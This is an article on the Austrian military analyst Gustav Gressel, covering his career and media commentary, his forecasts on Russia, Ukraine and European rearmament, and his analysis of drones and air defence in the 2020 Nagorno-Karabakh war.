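# Gustav Gressel: career and views on Russia, European defence and drone warfare

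## Career and role as a media commentator

Gustav Gressel is an Austrian military analyst who works on Russia, the war in Ukraine and the defence of Europe. He teaches and does research at the National Defence Academy in Vienna, the Austrian Armed Forces' highest institution for research and education. Before that he spent ten years in Berlin at the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank with offices in several European capitals. He is probably best known for explaining in the news how the war in Ukraine is going. Before he became a commentator, he served in the army and worked at the Austrian Ministry of Defence.

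### Radar officer and ministry official

The fullest list of his posts is in *Gustav GRESSEL*, a biography on the website of the College of Europe, a postgraduate institute. It begins with a job as a radar officer in the air defence of the Austrian Armed Forces. ECFR says he served in the army for five years. Neither source gives dates for his service, but a library record, Index Theologicus' *Gressel, Gustav Carl 1979-*, gives his birth year as 1979, and his first ministry job began in 2003. If he went straight from the army to the ministry, he served from about 1998.

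Air defence means the radars, guns and missiles that a force uses to find and shoot down aircraft, missiles and drones. First, the radar sends out a radio pulse and picks up the echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so an echo that returns after a thousandth of a second comes from an object about 150 kilometres away, and the antenna's direction gives the bearing. Operators then have to decide which echoes are aircraft and which are birds, rain or hillsides, whether an aircraft is friendly, and when to hand a target to the gun or missile crews.

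Electronic warfare means jamming, intercepting or deceiving an enemy's radio, radar and navigation signals. A jammer can hide a faint radar echo in noise, or send back false echoes so that the screen shows aircraft that aren't there. A radar also reveals its own position whenever it transmits, so its crew has to weigh the need to detect aircraft against the risk of being located.

This training is narrower than the label "military expert" suggests, since a radar officer doesn't lead infantry or plan an army's offensive. But it has turned out to be useful background for this war, because finding and stopping drones is an air-defence problem. Molin, Gressel and colleagues (2026) count about 52,400 attack drones that Russia launched at Ukraine in 2025 alone, in *Kriegsgeschehen / Verhandlungen*, an issue of the German periodical *Ukraine-Analysen*.

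From 2003 to 2006 Gressel was a research fellow of the ministry's Commissioner for Strategic Studies. He was then a desk officer for international security policy and strategy in its Bureau for Security Policy until 2014. Bundesheer's *Publikationen / Grundlagen*, the website of the ministry's present defence-policy branch, gives an idea of the work of such an office. Its subjects include an assessment of the risks facing Austria, the national security strategy, the country's part in EU defence policy, and the European Sky Shield Initiative, a scheme for buying air defences jointly. Gressel was also a research fellow at the International Institute for Liberal Politics in Vienna, but the biographies don't date that post.

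He has a master's degree in political science from Salzburg University and a doctorate in strategic studies from the Faculty of Military Sciences at the National University of Public Service in Budapest, which educates Hungarian officers, police and civil servants. Neither ECFR nor the College of Europe gives the dissertation's title or year. He probably received the doctorate between 2012 and about 2014, because the university has existed under that name only since 2012, and in an early author biography, Kyiv Post's *Gustav Gressel*, he already has the doctorate and has just joined ECFR. The degree could be older if his biographers use the new name for one of the colleges that merged into the university. Index Theologicus also lists a 2010 work of his, *Missile Defence in Europe*, which fits his interests but, on these dates, is probably not the thesis.

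### Berlin, and back to Vienna

Gressel moved to ECFR's Berlin office as a visiting fellow in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. He later became a senior policy fellow in the Wider Europe Programme, which covers Russia and Eastern Europe. One ECFR podcast introduced him as the programme's acting director.

Writing for a think tank differs from working for a ministry, even on the same subject. A desk officer drafts briefings for superiors, may see classified reports, and seldom signs anything the public reads. Any position the minister adopts becomes the government's. A think-tank fellow has much less access to classified material, publishes under his own name, and succeeds if officials and journalists take up his arguments. Below *Military lessons from Nagorno-Karabakh* (2020), Gressel's article on the war between Azerbaijan and Armenia, ECFR states that it takes no collective positions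 and that its publications represent only their authors' views.

His work at ECFR shows this freedom. ECFR's list of his publications includes a piece accusing Berlin of double standards over Nord Stream 2, the gas pipeline from Russia to Germany, and others calling for fighter jets for Ukraine and a "long-war plan" of European aid. A desk officer in the defence ministry of neutral Austria would be unlikely to publish any of these under his own name. The drawback is that think tanks depend on attention, and an analyst who wants governments to act has some reason to write in a tone meant to persuade them. Many of his ECFR titles and summaries urge action, using words such as "urgently" or "must".

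In 2024 he left ECFR and was a visiting fellow at the European Resilience Initiative Centre (ERIC), a smaller think tank in Berlin. He then returned to Vienna to work for the ministry again. The College of Europe calls him a senior lecturer and researcher at the National Defence Academy. The author note in *Ukraine-Analysen* of 24 February 2026 lists him as "Forscher und Hauptlehroffizier", roughly researcher and principal teaching officer.

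Gressel's new employer, the Landesverteidigungsakademie, is part of the armed forces and resembles a university. According to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025), it trains senior officers and civilian officials, runs the general staff course, and does research on subjects ranging from tactics and logistics to the theory of war. Its staff also write papers on which the armed forces base decisions. So Gressel's present job combines kinds of work he used to do in separate places.

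It is unclear whether he still has a tie to ECFR, because its website is inconsistent. In March 2026 his profile there was headed "ECFR Alumni" and described his fellowship in the past tense. In August 2026 the author box under the Nagorno-Karabakh article read "Associate Senior Fellow, European Security Programme". That title can't simply be left over from his old job, since the rank and programme are different. Perhaps ECFR gave him a looser affiliation after he left the staff, and one of the two pages is out of date. ECFR has published nothing that settles the question, and conference biographies don't help. The Pirate Security Conference's *Gustav Gressel*, for an event in 2026, still listed him as a senior policy fellow in Berlin.

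### In the media

According to ECFR, his opinions have appeared in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Economist* and *Foreign Policy*, the German-language papers *Die Welt*, *Bild* and *NZZ*, and the Polish daily *Rzeczpospolita*, as well as on broadcasters including Deutsche Welle, Al Jazeera, and Polish and Turkish state television. He speaks fluent German and English and conversational Spanish and Polish. Neither Russian nor Ukrainian is listed among his languages, which is a little surprising for someone who comments on the war in Ukraine. He may read them without claiming to speak them, but the public record doesn't show how well he understands sources in either language.

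At ECFR, Gressel regularly appeared on the podcasts, discussing Leopard 2 tanks, fighter jets and the state of the front with colleagues and once with Michael Kofman, an American specialist on the Russian military. ECFR's profile of him lists a panel on Ukraine held after Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office in early 2025, so he seems to have kept appearing at ECFR events after he left. Since returning to Vienna, he has written commentary for *Ukraine-Analysen* and a paper on Europe's gaps in armament for a conference at the Vienna University of Economics and Business (Gressel, 2026, *Nachrüstungsbedarf in Europa*).

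A long interview of 10 March 2026, *As Long as Putin Believes He Can Win, Serious Talks Are Unlikely* (2026), gives the best picture of how he works with a journalist. Vasyl Korotkyi conducted it for Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency, which published it in English. Ukrinform introduced him as a researcher at the Academy, "the country's leading intellectual center for the armed forces". Korotkyi asked him fourteen questions, including what would happen next in the American and Israeli war on Iran, whether Russia had reached its goals for the winter, whether Europeans would send troops to Ukraine, and whether France and Germany could build a joint nuclear umbrella.

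Some of Gressel's answers show the technical knowledge expected of a former radar officer and explain his reasoning in enough detail for readers to check it. Asked about the Flamingo, a Ukrainian cruise missile, he said that it is so large and heavy that it has to fly fairly high, where air defences and patrolling fighters can intercept it. He suspected that it was also somewhat inaccurate, because there were few photographs of successful strikes and the targets often lay outside cities. On Iran, he noted that the United States and Israel had needed two days to disable the country's air defences before drones could circle at high altitude and search for launchers. He said this approach would not work in the same way against Russia's much stronger defences.

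Other answers were about politics and motives. Gressel said that a German chancellor who embraced French nuclear strategy would run into trouble at home, to the benefit of the far-right AfD. He found Iran's choice of targets puzzling, and he thought Ukraine might be keeping the Flamingo away from cities so that Putin could not complain to Trump. These may well be good guesses, and he has written on Israel, Turkey and Iran before, but his training as a radar officer does not make them better than a well-read diplomat's. The agency printed both kinds of answer under the same label, "Austrian military expert".

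He also hedged a good deal. His first words on Iran were that it was difficult to say. He said it remained an open question whether Russia or Ukraine would collapse first, and called himself "cautiously optimistic".

Some of this caution was lost when Ukrinform cut the interview into short news items. The headline of one, *After summer it will become clear whether Russians retain offensive potential*, is more definite than the full text, in which Gressel said that by autumn it *should* become clear whether Russia could keep attacking. The same item changed his verdict on Russia's winter campaign from "some, but not much" progress to no significant progress. The two English versions are separate translations, which may explain some of the differences. The headline of another item, *Austrian expert*, is his remark that nothing would come of negotiations if Moscow sent Vladimir Medinsky, a Kremlin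 aide. None of this is serious distortion, but far more people read headlines than read fourteen answers, and the headlines make Gressel sound more certain than he did in the interview.

Ukrinform has also cited Gressel as background in an interview with another Austrian, a general named Karner. *Russia could attack EU country if it emerges victorious from war* was published after the Polish foreign minister's speech at the United Nations in September 2025. Near the end, it mentions in one sentence that Gressel, "lecturer at the National Defense Academy", had earlier warned that Russia might dare to attack a NATO country if it concluded that Europe could not defend itself without the United States. It does not include his argument for this.

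### How far to trust a military expert

Austria has other commentators of this type, including Colonel Markus Reisner, a serving officer who gives war briefings from the Theresian Military Academy, the army's officer school. *Austrian Colonel Analyzes Russia-Ukraine Drone-Driven Stalemate as Summer Offensive Looms* (Havelock, 2026) summarises an April 2026 briefing in which Reisner saw a stalemate along some 800 miles of front. Such commentators are paid by a defence ministry, which raises the question of how viewers should judge what they say.

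Their best argument is that such experts are scarce. *Autorität unter Vorbehalt*, an essay by Stefan Messingschlager published by Portal für Politikwissenschaft in October 2026, examines four German academics who became public authorities on the war, including the military historian Sönke Neitzel and the political scientist Carlo Masala. Messingschlager argues that few scholars study war continuously, and that in a crisis the public wants them to explain what is happening and judge what might come next. Neitzel complained in 2022 that Germany had completely forgotten how to read wars, while admitting that nobody knew how this one would develop. Messingschlager thinks good expertise handles uncertainty in a disciplined way rather than removing it. Gressel is not one of the four academics, but his answer about the Flamingo would meet that standard.

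Messingschlager also argues that public authority comes from a mixture of professional competence, skill with the media and the audience's trust. Only the first has much to do with being right. In the foreword to the annual report, the Academy's commander, Lieutenant General Erich Csitkovits, counts the staff's media presence during crises as impressive proof of their expertise, but it shows only that editors find them useful. Hardly any programme checks whether an analyst's past forecasts came true, and one who is clear, quick and available will be invited back either way.

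The mission statement of Gressel's employer, the Academy, commits its staff to freedom of research and teaching, and also to a "special relationship of loyalty" (*besonderes Treueverhältnis*) with the Republic of Austria and its basic values. In APA-OTS's *Bundesheer* (2026), a November press release on a conference at the Academy, Defence Minister Klaudia Tanner called scientific expertise an essential foundation of Austria's security. A sceptic could suspect that the Academy's experts will say what suits the defence ministry, which wants a bigger army.

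Gressel does not seem simply to repeat his minister's views. In the March interview he suggested a shared European nuclear umbrella, possibly including Ukraine. He is unlikely to have got that idea from his minister, since Austria is neutral and was a leading supporter of the 2017 UN treaty banning nuclear weapons. Still, people rarely criticise their own employer in public, and viewers cannot see what an expert leaves out. Ukrinform mentioned his post at the Academy but, unlike ECFR, included no notice about whose views he was expressing.

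Gressel openly wants Ukraine to win. When Korotkyi ended the interview by asking what he would like to say to Ukrainians on the fourth anniversary of the invasion, he answered, "Thank you." This sympathy could easily bias his forecasts, but it has not kept him from criticising Ukraine's army harshly. Two weeks before the interview, in *Ukraine-Analysen*, he blamed many of the army's losses on a Soviet military culture, poor training and the defence of cities for purely political reasons, and put the number of soldiers absent without leave at about 200,000. In the interview he said only that the Ukrainian side was "far from ideal" after four years and that some of the army's problems might ease over the summer, though none of Korotkyi's fourteen questions was about desertion or the high command.

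## Views on Russia, Ukraine and European rearmament

Gressel has published enough forecasts since 2015 for readers to check them against events. His underlying argument has hardly changed. He thinks that Russia rebuilt a usable army while Europe paid little attention, that Western hesitation encouraged Moscow to use it, and that Europe now has to be able to fight without the United States.

### Russia's rebuilt army

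In *Russia's Quiet Military Revolution*, an ECFR policy brief from October 2015, Gressel argued that the early stages of Russia's military reform, which dealt with people and readiness, had already produced results. He wrote that Western analysts had missed this because they looked only at equipment, which was the last stage of the reform. They saw an army still driving Soviet tanks and concluded that not much had changed.

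Russia began the reform after its war with Georgia in 2008, which it won clumsily. Commanders had to assemble units from several half-empty divisions, the officers barely knew each other, and troops fired on their own side. Russia then cut the number of officers, raised their pay fivefold, hired more professional soldiers and reduced its military schools and colleges from 65 to 10. It modelled some of the training on that of Switzerland and Austria. Gressel, who had worked in the Austrian ministry until the year before he wrote this, describes both countries' ministries as happy to please Moscow.

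The next step in the reform was to improve readiness. A Soviet division had only 50 to 75 per cent of its soldiers in peacetime and called up reservists before a war, which took time and gave the neighbours warning. Before the reform, some divisions had needed about a year to get ready for Chechnya. Russia turned 23 divisions into 40 smaller brigades that, in theory, could deploy within 24 hours. Gressel acknowledged that they could not yet do so. Still, during the fighting in eastern Ukraine, Russia kept between 40,000 and 150,000 combat-ready men at the border, many in the field for months, while holding exercises elsewhere with up to 80,000 more.

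European armies looked weaker than their size suggested. The European Defence Agency rated just 30.9 per cent of European land forces as deployable, and 7.5 per cent as deployable for long periods. Analysts often pointed out that only 65 per cent of Russia's new brigades were ready for combat, but Gressel warned that the two sets of figures are hard to compare. Distance also favoured Russia, because NATO's main bases in western Germany are about 1,700 kilometres from the Baltic border, while Moscow is 570 to 700 kilometres away. In a 2009 exercise, the Russian army had practised seizing the Baltic states and launching nuclear strikes on Poland to keep NATO out.

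He concluded from this that Russia could overwhelm any neighbour the West left alone, but could not challenge the West as a whole without allies. He did not think an attack on a NATO country was imminent, though he would not rule one out.

Other analysts drew more cautious conclusions from the same events. A paper from Ifri, a French think tank, suggested that the easy capture of Crimea might be a special case, and noted that Russia had sent only several tank battalions and artillery batteries into eastern Ukraine. EUISS, the EU's security studies institute, thought that sanctions, inflation and cheap oil were already undermining the build-up. Gressel agreed with much of the economic argument, and thought Russia could not meet its target for new armoured vehicles in five years, "even in a militarised police state".

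The full invasion of February 2022 showed that Gressel was about half right. Russia could assemble a large army and send it to war, and Europe was badly prepared. But the columns that drove on Kyiv ran short of supplies and coordinated poorly, faults he thought the reform had largely fixed. In his defence, he had only said that Russia could beat an *isolated* neighbour, and Ukraine had Western intelligence and anti-tank missiles. I don't think this justifies the claim, because Russia gave up on Kyiv after about five weeks, before most of the heavy Western weapons arrived.

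He also underestimated Russia in Syria, where its air force had just intervened. He expected a large deployment so far from home to expose Russia's weaknesses soon. But Russia kept the deployment small, left most of the ground fighting to others, and helped Bashar al-Assad hold on to power until December 2024. In February 2016, Gressel (2016) noted that assessments of the campaign differed considerably.

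*Fellow Travellers*, which ECFR published in July 2017, assessed how pro-Western or anti-Western Europe's political parties were. Researchers and journalists in the EU countries answered 12 multiple-choice questions about their national parties, on subjects such as NATO, sanctions, migration and free trade. Gressel had enough data to score 181 of the 252 parties in the national parliaments and the European Parliament. Of those, 61 scored as more anti-Western than pro-Western, including mainstream parties such as Austria's Social Democrats and People's Party. He put Austria among the five countries whose party systems leaned anti-Western overall.

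The survey is better evidence of shared opinions than of ties to Moscow. Some parties did have ties, such as the Austrian Freedom Party and Italy's Lega Nord, which had signed cooperation pacts with Putin's party. But a party could also rank as anti-Western because it disliked free trade and refugees. Fratelli d'Italia ranked as the fifth most anti-Western party in Europe, yet its leader, Giorgia Meloni, firmly backed Ukraine when she became prime minister in 2022. In the annex, Gressel conceded that one question combined the EU and NATO despite complaints from researchers in non-aligned countries. An Austrian party can easily want the EU without NATO, so the question may have made Gressel's own country look more anti-Western than it is.

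Gressel also underestimated the trend he was warning about in the brief. He thought it "rather unlikely" that the most anti-Western parties would enter power any time soon, but the Freedom Party joined Austria's government five months later, and Lega and the Five Star Movement, also on his list, took office in Italy the following June.

### Western hesitation

Gressel wrote ECFR's *Why Russia could invade Ukraine again* in late 2021, as Russian troops gathered near the border. Kyrylo Budanov of Ukraine's military intelligence had just published a sketch of a possible invasion, in which 40 Russian battalion groups would conquer everything up to the Dnieper, including Kyiv. Gressel thought the Russian army was "perfectly capable" of this, but that it would suffer heavy losses because Ukraine's army had improved greatly since 2014. He did not expect Russia to win as swiftly as it had in Georgia,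 and he thought a bombing campaign would take long enough for the West to react.

So he thought a limited offensive from Donbas was most likely. Russia could deny involvement, frighten Kyiv into accepting its terms, and stop if things went badly. The large force on the border would still help by pinning down Ukrainian brigades elsewhere.

On 24 February 2022 Russia launched the all-out invasion instead. Gressel had been right about the danger but wrong about Russia's plan. He correctly predicted that Ukraine would fight and that there would be no quick victory. However, he overrated the Russian army, which proved incapable of the operation in Budanov's sketch.

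Some other forecasters did better and some did worse. Saradzhyan (2021), in *Why There Won't Be a People's Republic of Left-Bank Ukraine Just Yet*, named Andrew Weiss and Eugene Rumer of the Carnegie Endowment among those who thought an invasion was increasingly likely. In Russia Matters' press digest, *Russia Analytical Report, Nov. 29-Dec. 6, 2021* (2021), Angela Stent of Brookings found it hard to see what Russia would gain from a new assault, and Stephen Kinzer expected heavy sanctions and fierce resistance to restrain Russia. Kinzer was right about the sanctions and the resistance, but Putin invaded anyway, so an argument that a Russian attack would be irrational does not show that Russia won't attack.

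Gressel blamed Berlin and Paris for resisting a stronger NATO response. He wanted the West to threaten more than sanctions, which Moscow had probably allowed for already, and to move NATO troops to Poland, Slovakia or Romania. Western governments relied mainly on the threat of sanctions, and Russia invaded. The invasion fits his theory that hesitation invites force but doesn't prove it. Putin seems to have expected Ukraine to collapse within days, so he may not have cared much about a few more NATO battalions in Romania.

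In ECFR's *The case for sending fighter jets to Ukraine*, of 28 April 2023, Gressel argued that Ukraine needed fighters to counter Russian aircraft that had begun dropping glide bombs. These are ordinary bombs with a cheap kit that lets them fly 40 to 70 kilometres after release. The aircraft stayed out of reach of Ukraine's short-range defences, and Ukraine kept its longer-range missile systems well behind the front to protect them from drones and artillery, so only fighters could drive the bombers away.

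Ukraine's fighters were poorly equipped to do it. Their main missile, the R-27, had a range of 75 kilometres, compared with up to 190 for the Russian R-77 and at least 300 for the R-37M. The R-27 also homed in on radar echoes from its target, so the pilot had to keep the fighter's radar on the Russian aircraft until the missile hit. A Russian pilot could fire and turn away, because the newer Russian missiles carry their own radar. American F-16s with AIM-120 missiles would let Ukrainian pilots do the same, although Gressel admitted that the Russian missiles would still have a longer range.

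The best objection came from Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. In RUSI's *Tanks for Ukraine once seemed unthinkable* (2023), he said that Russian air defences would constrain Western jets as much as they constrained Ukraine's existing jets. In RUSI's *Military briefing* (2023), he added that Western jets would have to fly low on ground-support missions, which would limit their effect. Low flying is also a problem for Gressel's plan, because a missile launched from low altitude has to climb through thicker air and loses much of its range. *First tanks, fighters next*, from the Dutch think tank HCSS, suggested that more ground-based air defence and long-range weapons might help sooner.

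The jets also raised fears of escalation, which people could share without supporting Russia. On ECFR's podcast, Mark Leonard asked Gressel whether the jets would arrive in time for Ukraine's counter-offensive and raised the question of Putin's reaction. Improve the News' *UK, Netherlands Agree on 'International Coalition' for Ukraine Fighter Jets* summarises the pro-Russian version of the worry, that the more weapons Western countries send, the more Russia regards them as participants in the war.

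Gressel predicted that Washington could not hold out for long, and President Biden agreed to support training on F-16s about three weeks later. The first jets reached Ukraine only in the summer of 2024, long after the counter-offensive had failed. Russia did not attack a NATO country in response, which counts against the more alarmed forecasts but does not prove there was no risk. The jets did not stop the glide bombs, however. Ukraine used the aircraft largely against cruise missiles and drones, away from the front. Because the jets came late, in small numbers and in older versions, they were a poor test of what Gressel had asked for, but Bronk's prediction looks more accurate than Gressel's.

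By then Gressel expected less himself. In ECFR's *Ukraine’s survival* (2024) he wrote that old F-16s might protect cities but would struggle to contain Russian aircraft near the front. He began by admitting that 2023 had gone towards the worse end of his expectations. Ukraine had fired 2.3 million shells that year, of which only 300,000 were European, and it depended on an American Congress that was arguing about aid. CEPA's *2024 Ukraine’s Year of Hope or Disaster* (2024) reported that January ended without agreement on a $61 billion package. Gressel offered three scenarios:

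| | American politics | The war |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Trump cannot run; Biden sends more aid | Ukraine blunts Russian attacks and prepares to retake land in 2025 |
| Intermediate | Republicans trade aid for their own projects | Ukraine gives up some of Donbas but holds its lines |
| Negative | Republicans block aid; Trump beats Biden | Russia breaks through in places; 10 million Ukrainians have fled to the EU |
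| What happened | Congress passed the aid in April; Trump beat Kamala Harris | Ukraine lost ground in Donbas, but its lines did not collapse |

Trump won the 2024 US election, as in Gressel's negative scenario, but the situation on the battlefield roughly matched his intermediate one. Gressel had feared that European governments would panic and halt their deliveries after a Trump victory, but they did not. The EU was sheltering a little over four million Ukrainians. None of his scenarios included Ukraine's invasion of Russia's Kursk region in August.

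This sort of forecast is hard to score because good, middling and bad outcomes cover most of what can happen, and Gressel gave no probabilities. Simon and Boswinkel (2024), who surveyed similar exercises, noted that he also set out the conditions leading to each outcome. Those conditions were the more useful part, and he was right that shortages of shells and soldiers would matter. His firmest claim was that "only binary outcomes are possible", with either Russia or Ukraine winning. In June 2026 the war was still going on and neither side had won.

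### Arming without the United States

Gressel presented his plan for European rearmament at a conference in Vienna on 23 January 2026. In the paper, which is short and mostly a list, he divides Europe's needs into two waves.

The first began on 24 February 2022, when European governments again saw Russia as a military threat and had to provide the forces that NATO's plans had always assumed. This meant fully equipping mechanised units and giving light infantry more protection and firepower. Armies had to rebuild what they had let shrink over 30 years, such as air defence, artillery, armoured engineers and electronic warfare, and air forces had to relearn how to destroy enemy air defences. They also needed reserves of people and equipment to replace losses. Gressel says governments did this only partly and half-heartedly, despite Germany's talk of a *Zeitenwende*, or turning point.

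Ammunition was on the list too. Planners measure stocks in combat-day supplies (*Kampftagessätze*), the amount that a force expects to use in one day of fighting. The target is 30, and Gressel contrasts it with 5 before 2022. But the total depends on two numbers:

ammunition needed = number of days × expected use per day

Gressel wants armies to recalculate how much ammunition they would use each day in an intensive war between states, because a stockpile target set in days depends on that figure. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a brigade planned to use 500 shells a day and held five days' supply, or 2,500 shells. A 30-day supply would be 15,000. If planners now look at Ukraine and expect 1,500 shells a day, the brigade needs 45,000, or 18 times its old stock. A government that keeps the old daily figure can announce that it has met the 30-day target with 15,000 shells, which would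 last only ten days.

Ukraine fired 2.3 million shells in 2023, or about 6,300 a day and 190,000 every 30 days. At that rate, the 300,000 European shells lasted less than seven weeks. Ukraine was short of ammunition and would have fired more if it could, so these figures understate its need. Thirty days is also a short time for a stockpile to cover, because it has to last until factories can keep up. In 2015 Gressel pointed out that European allies ran out of ammunition after a month of bombing Libya, a far weaker enemy.

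Throughout this first wave of rearmament, Europeans assumed that the United States would supply the command, logistics and reconnaissance their armies needed to fight together in large operations. They also bought American air-defence and air-combat systems, partly because American factories could produce far more ammunition for these systems. In Gressel's view, Trump's election made this approach obsolete overnight ("über Nacht").

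The second wave therefore includes capabilities the Americans used to provide and others made necessary by new technology. Europe needs reconnaissance and communications satellites, radar aircraft to direct air operations, tankers and transport planes. It also needs headquarters able to command a corps or a whole army, with tens of thousands of soldiers or more. Gressel adds mass production of small drones, local defence against them, undersea surveillance, sea drones for attacking ports and merchant shipping, and ballistic missiles for targets deep inside Russia. The list ends with nuclear deterrence, above all non-strategic weapons, which have shorter ranges or smaller yields than the missiles meant to destroy an enemy's cities and silos.

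This is a big change from 2015, when he wrote that there was no substitute for the United States as a nuclear power and that it would probably never leave Europe entirely. In 2018, in ECFR's *Under the gun*, he still presented rearmament as a route to arms control. The Vienna paper gives no prices or order of priority, which is a serious gap because a government that can afford only half the list needs to know what to buy first.

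"Obsolete overnight" is also too strong. ECFR's June 2026 proposal, *Making defence European again*, says roughly 75,000 American troops are still in Europe and calls NATO the backbone of Europe's security. It recommends defending Europe with American help where possible, with less of it where necessary, and without it "if it comes to that". But Gressel had good reason to distrust Washington. The Centre for European Reform (CER) describes an American peace plan of November 2025 that would have rewarded Russia for its aggression and left Ukraine less able to resist another attack.

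The ECFR proposal covers who would give the orders, which Gressel's list mostly leaves out. NATO's three regional commands, which Europeans agreed in February 2026 to take over, would become headquarters for groups of neighbouring countries. Governments would authorise the commanders in advance to activate certain forces, so the commanders would not have to wait for all 32 members to agree. The EU would provide money and political backing. The plan assumes that Washington will cooperate in the handover, whereas Gressel treats American support as gone. On nuclear weapons, the ECFR paper treats hopes for an EU deterrent as premature and relies on Britain and France, while Gressel wants a wider range of smaller weapons but doesn't say who should own them.

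A more basic objection is that Russia may not intend to attack NATO. Eugene Rumer, one of the analysts who took the invasion threat seriously in 2021, thinks Russia is unlikely to attack another European country while the war in Ukraine lasts. He also warns that European rearmament, and new nuclear arsenals in particular, will make Russia feel less secure. In *Right-Sizing the Russian Threat*, Thomas Graham wants Europe to combine deterrence with diplomacy and aim for stable coexistence. These arguments are much stronger against the ballistic missiles, sea drones and nuclear weapons on Gressel's list than against shells or air defences, which Russia has little reason to fear.

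But Rumer allows that Russia could attack through miscalculation, as it did in 2022. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, a campaign of conquest is unlikely, but a limited incursion into NATO's north-east is likely within three years. Russia's aim would be to show that the allies will not defend each other. Troops who can reach Estonia in two days may be more useful against such an incursion than another ballistic missile.

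ECFR's *The ticking clock* lists three conditions for a Russian attack: a ceasefire that frees Russian forces, enough military strength, and a belief in Moscow that NATO is weak and divided. If the fighting stops, Russia would support Rumer and Graham's view by sending its brigades home and cutting arms production, and Gressel's by moving them to the Baltic and Finnish borders and keeping the factories running. Intentions are harder to observe. Ethik und Militär's *How Russia Could Escalate Its War on Europe* warns that the commonly cited date of 2029 or 2030 gives a false sense of certainty, because it describes when Russia could be ready, not what it will decide. Satellites and corps headquarters take years to build, so European governments will have to place most of their orders before they know which view is right.

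## Views on drones, air defence and autonomous weapons

In his January 2026 paper, Gressel wrote that drones, automation and AI had opened new gaps in Europe's forces. He had warned about some of these gaps in *Military lessons from Nagorno-Karabakh*, an article written for ECFR in November 2020, about two weeks after the war there ended. The article also contains the only forecast about AI that he has argued for at any length.

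Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders. In 2020 most of its people were Armenians, and Armenian forces had held it since 1994. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September and, after 44 days, had retaken enough territory to force a ceasefire. It published videos of drones blowing up Armenian vehicles, and many viewers concluded that Azerbaijan had won because of its drones.

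### How Gressel explained the war

Gressel began with Russia, Armenia's ally. Moscow had signalled from the start that it would not help Armenian forces outside Armenia's borders, and he thought it welcomed the pressure on Nikol Pashinyan, the prime minister who had come to power in a revolution in 2018. Turkey could therefore safely base F-16 fighters in Azerbaijan, and these kept Armenian ground-attack aircraft out of the fight. Armenia had just received Su-30 fighters from Russia but never sent them against the drones. Gressel said this was because Russia didn't want Armenia to clash with Turkey. He wrote that Russia served up air superiority "on a diplomatic silver platter", which he called decisive.

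Armenia then had to stop the drones from the ground. Its best air-defence systems, the S-300 and the Buk, dated from the 1980s, and their designers had expected fast jets. To get rid of echoes from hills and rain, such a radar measures how fast each object is approaching or receding and discards the slow ones. It can do this because movement changes the frequency of the echo:

frequency shift = 2 × speed towards the radar ÷ wavelength

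On a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a jet approaching at 250 metres per second shifts the frequency of the echo by about 16,700 hertz. A drone approaching at 35 metres per second shifts it by only about 2,300 hertz, and a drone flying across the beam shifts it by almost nothing. A filter that removes clutter can therefore also remove the drone. Gressel added that much of the computing in these systems was fixed in the hardware, so Armenia could not change the filter without an extensive refit.

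The systems also lacked plot fusion, which combines the raw echoes from several radars into one picture. Without it, each radar has to separate real targets from noise by itself, and it has to ignore weak echoes or false ones will fill the screen. Suppose, for illustration, that noise produces a false echo at a given spot once in every 1,000 sweeps. If the noise in two radars is unrelated, both will show a false echo at the same spot only once in a million sweeps, so two weak echoes that coincide probably come from a real object. Fusion also helps because a drone flying across one radar's beam may be heading straight for another.

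According to Gressel, none of the air-defence systems that Russia had exported to Syria, Turkey, North Korea or Iran could do this, so he thought it premature to conclude from Armenia's defeat that the systems guarding Russia's own bases were bad. Armenia also had no jammer that could cut the radio links between the drones and their pilots.

Gressel thought Armenia had the better officers and the more motivated soldiers, so Azerbaijan needed to offset these advantages. Its drones located the front-line positions and then the reserves behind them. Artillery shelled the positions, while rockets and missiles hit the reserves or destroyed the bridges and roads they needed. The mountains, which Armenia had expected to help the defence, often left only one road to the front. Once a position was isolated, Azerbaijani troops could overwhelm it, bring up more shells overnight and repeat the procedure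 the next day.

He concluded from this that most EU armies "would do as miserably as the Armenian army" in a modern war. Most European armies had given up their self-propelled anti-aircraft guns after the Cold War and relied on shoulder-fired missiles, whose operators can't hit a small drone they can't see. Only France and Germany had anti-drone jammers, and those were short-range.

Gressel was less impressed by the videos and thought the claimed vehicle losses were probably exaggerated. He pointed to a report that counted more destroyed tanks than Armenia had in service. Press coverage left out most of this. Yerepouni News, which passed on a summary from Middle East Monitor, led with the Turkish drones and omitted Russia's role. It also said France and Germany had air defences that could protect their ground forces, but Gressel had credited them only with jammers and equipment for protecting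 bases. A pull quote on ECFR's own page greatly overstates his claim by crediting Russia with providing "victory" instead of "air superiority".

### Did drones win the war?

*Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, by the military analyst Eado Hecht (2022), provides the best check on the numbers. It compares the Azerbaijani president's list of destroyed Armenian equipment with photographs and videos collected by Oryx, a group of independent researchers. The images covered nearly 60 per cent of the list, and drones had destroyed 75 per cent of the equipment in them. So drones definitely destroyed about 45 per cent of the claimed total (0.6 × 0.75).

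That is a large share, but it comes to 563 targets in 44 days, or about 13 a day. If drones also destroyed three-quarters of the equipment that nobody photographed, the figure rises to 22 a day. That estimate may well be too high, because drones, unlike howitzers, film their own strikes. Azerbaijan still lost at least 2,900 soldiers, compared with almost 4,000 on the Armenian side, and its first ground attacks failed. Hecht concluded that Azerbaijan could not have had the same success without drones, but that drones did not win the war alone.

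Hecht's breakdown of the targets supports Gressel's account of the tactics. Of the photographed drone hits, 38 per cent were on artillery, 28 per cent on trucks and only 22 per cent on tanks and other armoured vehicles. Most of the strikes hit guns, reserves and supplies behind the front line.

In *The 2020 Nagorno Karabakh War*, an article for a Royal Air Force journal, Chris Whelan also credits coordination between drones and other arms. Whelan agrees with Gressel about air superiority and plot fusion, but cites him for both, so this isn't independent support. The article is more useful where Whelan adds to Gressel's account or contradicts it.

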